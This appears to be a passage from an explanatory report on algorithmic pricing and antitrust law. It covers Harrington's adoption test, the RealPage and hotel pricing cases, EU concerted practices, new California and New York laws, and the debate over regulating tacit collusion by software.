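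Empty apartments are ambiguous evidence as well. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol note in a PYMNTS article that a landlord who rents out an apartment today gives up the chance of a better-paying tenant next month. So keeping it empty for a while can make sense even without a cartel. They also argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when the number of apartments is fixed, which would explain why the estimated effect is small.

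### Harrington's adoption test

Rivals may choose the same software because it is good. Courts often ask whether a firm did something that would have lost it money unless its rivals did the same, but that question is little help here because software that estimates demand better is profitable to use even if no rival buys it. Harrington instead examines what kind of program the supplier would want to design.

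In Harrington's model there are many sellers. One that charges $p$ while its rivals charge $P$ on average sells

$$a-bp+dP$$

units. The level of demand, $a$, keeps changing. The supplier's program can follow it, while a seller without the program has to choose one price and keep it.

Suppose a group of sellers adopts the program on the understanding that either all of them do or none. Each member then values the program at the profit it earns in the group minus the profit it would earn if no seller had the program. The supplier can charge the highest fee by maximizing the members' profits, so it sets their prices as a cartel's manager would. A larger group has fewer outsiders undercutting it, so it can charge higher prices.

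A seller that decides for itself whether to subscribe compares its profit with and without the program, assuming its rivals use it. If the program kept prices high, staying out and undercutting the subscribers would be more attractive. High prices therefore don't help the supplier sell subscriptions, and only the program's better reading of demand does. In the model, the supplier's best program sets the same average price that sellers would charge if it didn't exist.

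The table works this out for $b=1$, $d=0.5$, no costs and an average $a$ of 1,500.

| Share of sellers using the program | Users' average price if they adopted together | Other sellers' price in that case | Everyone's average price if they adopted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,073 | 1,006 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,171 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 1,306 | 1,061 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,500 | – | 1,000 |

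So the test is whether the average price users charge rises with the number of users. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents in neighborhoods where more buildings used the same software, which looks like the second column.

The test has to average over booms and slumps. The program reacts more strongly to demand when more sellers use it, so in a boom its prices would rise with adoption even if sellers subscribed separately. This probably doesn't explain the rental data, because Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents in neighborhoods with more users in nearly every year they studied.

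A more serious problem is that the supplier may act alone. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, accepts that a supplier may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' support or knowledge. One reason, Calder-Wang and Kim suggest, is that rising profits would persuade existing customers to stay. Prices would then rise with adoption even though no landlord had agreed to anything. A positive result is good evidence about how the supplier designed the program but weaker evidence about what the landlords knew.

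### What the law calls an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Rivals who merely watch and follow each other engage in "conscious parallelism", which is lawful, as the Text Messaging decision illustrates. In a hub-and-spoke case, each landlord has a contract with the supplier, but the plaintiffs must also show that the landlords had an understanding with one another, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel.

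Without a record of such an understanding, courts look for circumstantial evidence known as "plus factors". In the rental cases, judges considered it significant that landlords gave private data to a company that also advised their competitors, and that the landlords raised rents even when this left apartments empty.

The judge in the renters' case against RealPage allowed it to proceed but applied the "rule of reason", under which plaintiffs have to prove that the conduct did more harm than good. Ordinary price-fixing falls under a stricter rule, which makes it illegal without any such weighing. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge hesitated to apply the stricter rule because the landlords had joined at different times, hadn't spoken to each other directly, hadn't fully handed over their pricing and had no means of enforcement,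 and because the technology was new. A different judge did apply it in a similar case against Yardi, another supplier. The Yardi ruling seems to fit the economics better, at least on timing and communication, because landlords who share a program don't need to talk or start on the same day to coordinate prices.

Private data has mattered a lot in the hotel cases. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels did not break the law by using the same pricing software. The National Law Review notes that the software did not share confidential information among the hotels. The guests who sued had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim by then, so the court ruled only on the hotels' contracts with the supplier. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Another appeals court has since revived a similar lawsuit over Atlantic City hotels. *Are Algorithms Enabling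 Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026) attributes the different outcome to the role of non-public data in that case.

The EU's rules reach somewhat further, covering both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without making an agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered Eturas, an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agents shared. Its administrator had sent the agents a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that judges could presume that agents who knew about the message had joined in, unless they had distanced themselves from it, even without proof that the agents had talked to each other. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission warns that collecting competitors' sensitive data in one supplier's pricing tool could amount to collusion, although feeding public data to pricing software is generally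 lawful.

### Why signalling and decoding differ in law

Separate pricing programs that use only public prices are harder to bring under either set of rules. In a 2017 note to the OECD, the European Union said it was not obvious that decoding a rival's prices counts as communication. A petrol station can learn from price boards how its rival reacts, even though the rival did not choose to share its strategy and may prefer to keep it hidden. EU law lets companies adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, and decoding is a thorough way of doing that.

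Signalling looks more like communication, because the sender acts in order to be understood. Regulators have been most confident when the signal was useless to buyers, like the airline fares that nobody could buy yet. The European Commission took up a comparable case against 14 container shipping lines, which regularly announced intended price increases weeks ahead without committing to them. In 2016 the lines settled by promising to publish prices at most 31 days in advance and to be bound by them as maximums, so customers could rely on the announcements.

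A brief price rise falls between these cases. Customers can buy at the higher price, and the seller loses sales by charging it, so a court would find it hard to distinguish from an ordinary business decision. A ten-minute rise at three in the morning, repeated every night until a rival follows, would be easier to treat as a message. Some tests that a seller would run to learn how a rival sets prices involve the same price changes, so a court might have to decide what the seller intended, which is difficult when a learning program chose the price.

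### How the RealPage cases ended

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. As Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported, a federal judge approved it in May 2026. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Under the terms that the Justice Department published, RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent
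- train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases
- estimate no geographic effects for areas smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the prices of competing users
- accept a monitor appointed by the court

The first two terms treat the software's daily operation separately from its training. The software can still be trained on last year's leases to estimate how renters respond to prices in general, but it can no longer look up what the building next door charged this week.

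Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a sham because landlords can fix prices with public data too. RealPage said the terms confirmed that changes it had already made or planned were legal. Hepner has a point, since a program that maximises its users' joint profit would still do so with public data, only less precisely. But the settlement also bans features that align competing users' prices. That ban may matter most, and its effect will depend on the monitor.

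A court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in a separate lawsuit against RealPage and about 50 large landlords and managers, according to an October 2026 filing described by Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover anyone who rented an apartment in a building licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. If renters of 4.2 million apartments had overpaid by Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 a month throughout those seven years, the total would be about $9 billion, and the settlements would return about 4% of it. This rough comparison assumes the coordination that the defendants dispute.

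Several state cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that in September 2026 a group of states told the court that the federal settlement does not end their claims against RealPage. Landlords have been settling one at a time. Courthouse News reports that Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) describes a deal of the same size. Because of the many settlements, the main RealPage cases have ended without a verdict on whether the landlords colluded.

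### The new state laws and the federal bill

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, amended the state's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. It forbids agreements among competitors to use a "common pricing algorithm". PYMNTS summarises the definition as any technology that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to recommend, align or otherwise influence prices. The definition isn't limited to private data, and the law covers every industry. It also forbids coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price, and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage. Using the same software as a rival remains legal if there is no agreement or coercion.

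New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rental housing but is stricter there. It applies to services that collect rents or similar information from two or more landlords, process it with an algorithm and recommend rents or lease terms. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on such recommendations as having agreed not to compete, whether or not the data were public.

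The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (S.232), introduced in early 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. In some circumstances, it would also require courts to presume that firms sharing an algorithm had an agreement. LegisTrack describes a narrow defense for defendants who can show they didn't know about the private data. Companies with revenue of at least $5 million a year would have to tell customers and workers when an algorithm sets prices or pay. Firms would also have to report on their algorithms when the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission asks (U.S. Congress, 2025). As of December 2026, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January.

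The federal bill, like the RealPage settlement, would target private data, while the two states' laws also cover programs that run on public prices. Critics of the settlement are divided on whether restrictions should extend that far.

### Whether to go further

Donald Turner, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in the 1960s, made the classic objection to banning tacit collusion. The objection is that a court has nothing to forbid, because it can't order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road, and judges are badly placed to set prices. Meher Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that software removes this difficulty, because a court can order a firm to stop using a particular program and still leave it free to read public prices and automate its pricing in some other way. Software also makes the conduct easier to prove, since experts can examine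 a program but not a manager's mind. Sethi concludes that the Sherman Act already covers algorithmic tacit collusion, as a "tacit agreement".

Sethi proposes a different check for each kind of software. Experts would search hand-written rules for instructions that make the firm's price depend on its rivals' in a collusive way. They would run learning programs in a simulated market to see whether the programs settle on rewards and punishments. For shared services, they would apply Harrington's test.

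The first two checks look less reliable than Sethi suggests. Brown and MacKay's fast seller raised everyone's prices with a rule that always charged 8% less than its rival, which an expert could easily mistake for fierce competition. A simulation designed to detect punishment would also miss the no-regret programs that keep prices high without threats. Its result would also depend on which rival the expert simulated, because programs that collude with their training partner often stop when paired with a new one. Harrington's test avoids these problems because it uses real prices, but it applies only where rivals share a supplier.

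Gardner and Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, see no need for new rules. They argue that firms have to track competitors' prices to compete, that software lets them do it cheaply, and that small firms that can't afford to build a pricing system can buy the same tools as large ones. They think the hotel and rental cases show that existing law can separate harmful uses from harmless ones, and that loosening the zoning rules that keep new landlords out would do more good than new pricing rules. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, agrees that existing law is enough to prosecute cartels that use algorithms to carry out an agreement.

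Gardner and Londoño concede that settlements bind only the parties and set no precedent, so the RealPage settlements leave the law less certain than their argument requires. They also rely on the finding that collusion among learning programs weakens when new competitors enter, but in Calvano and colleagues' test much of the collusion survived.

Harrington takes a position between the two camps, finding existing competition law inadequate for shared pricing services but calling a ban on rivals using the same supplier "extreme and unjustified by the existing evidence". Such a ban would sacrifice benefits like the lower rents that adopters charged in the recession. Limits on data also have a drawback, because a program with less information about current demand will follow the market less closely. They may also fail to lower prices, since patient programs in Wang and Ye's simulations colluded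 more when they had no information about the state of demand.
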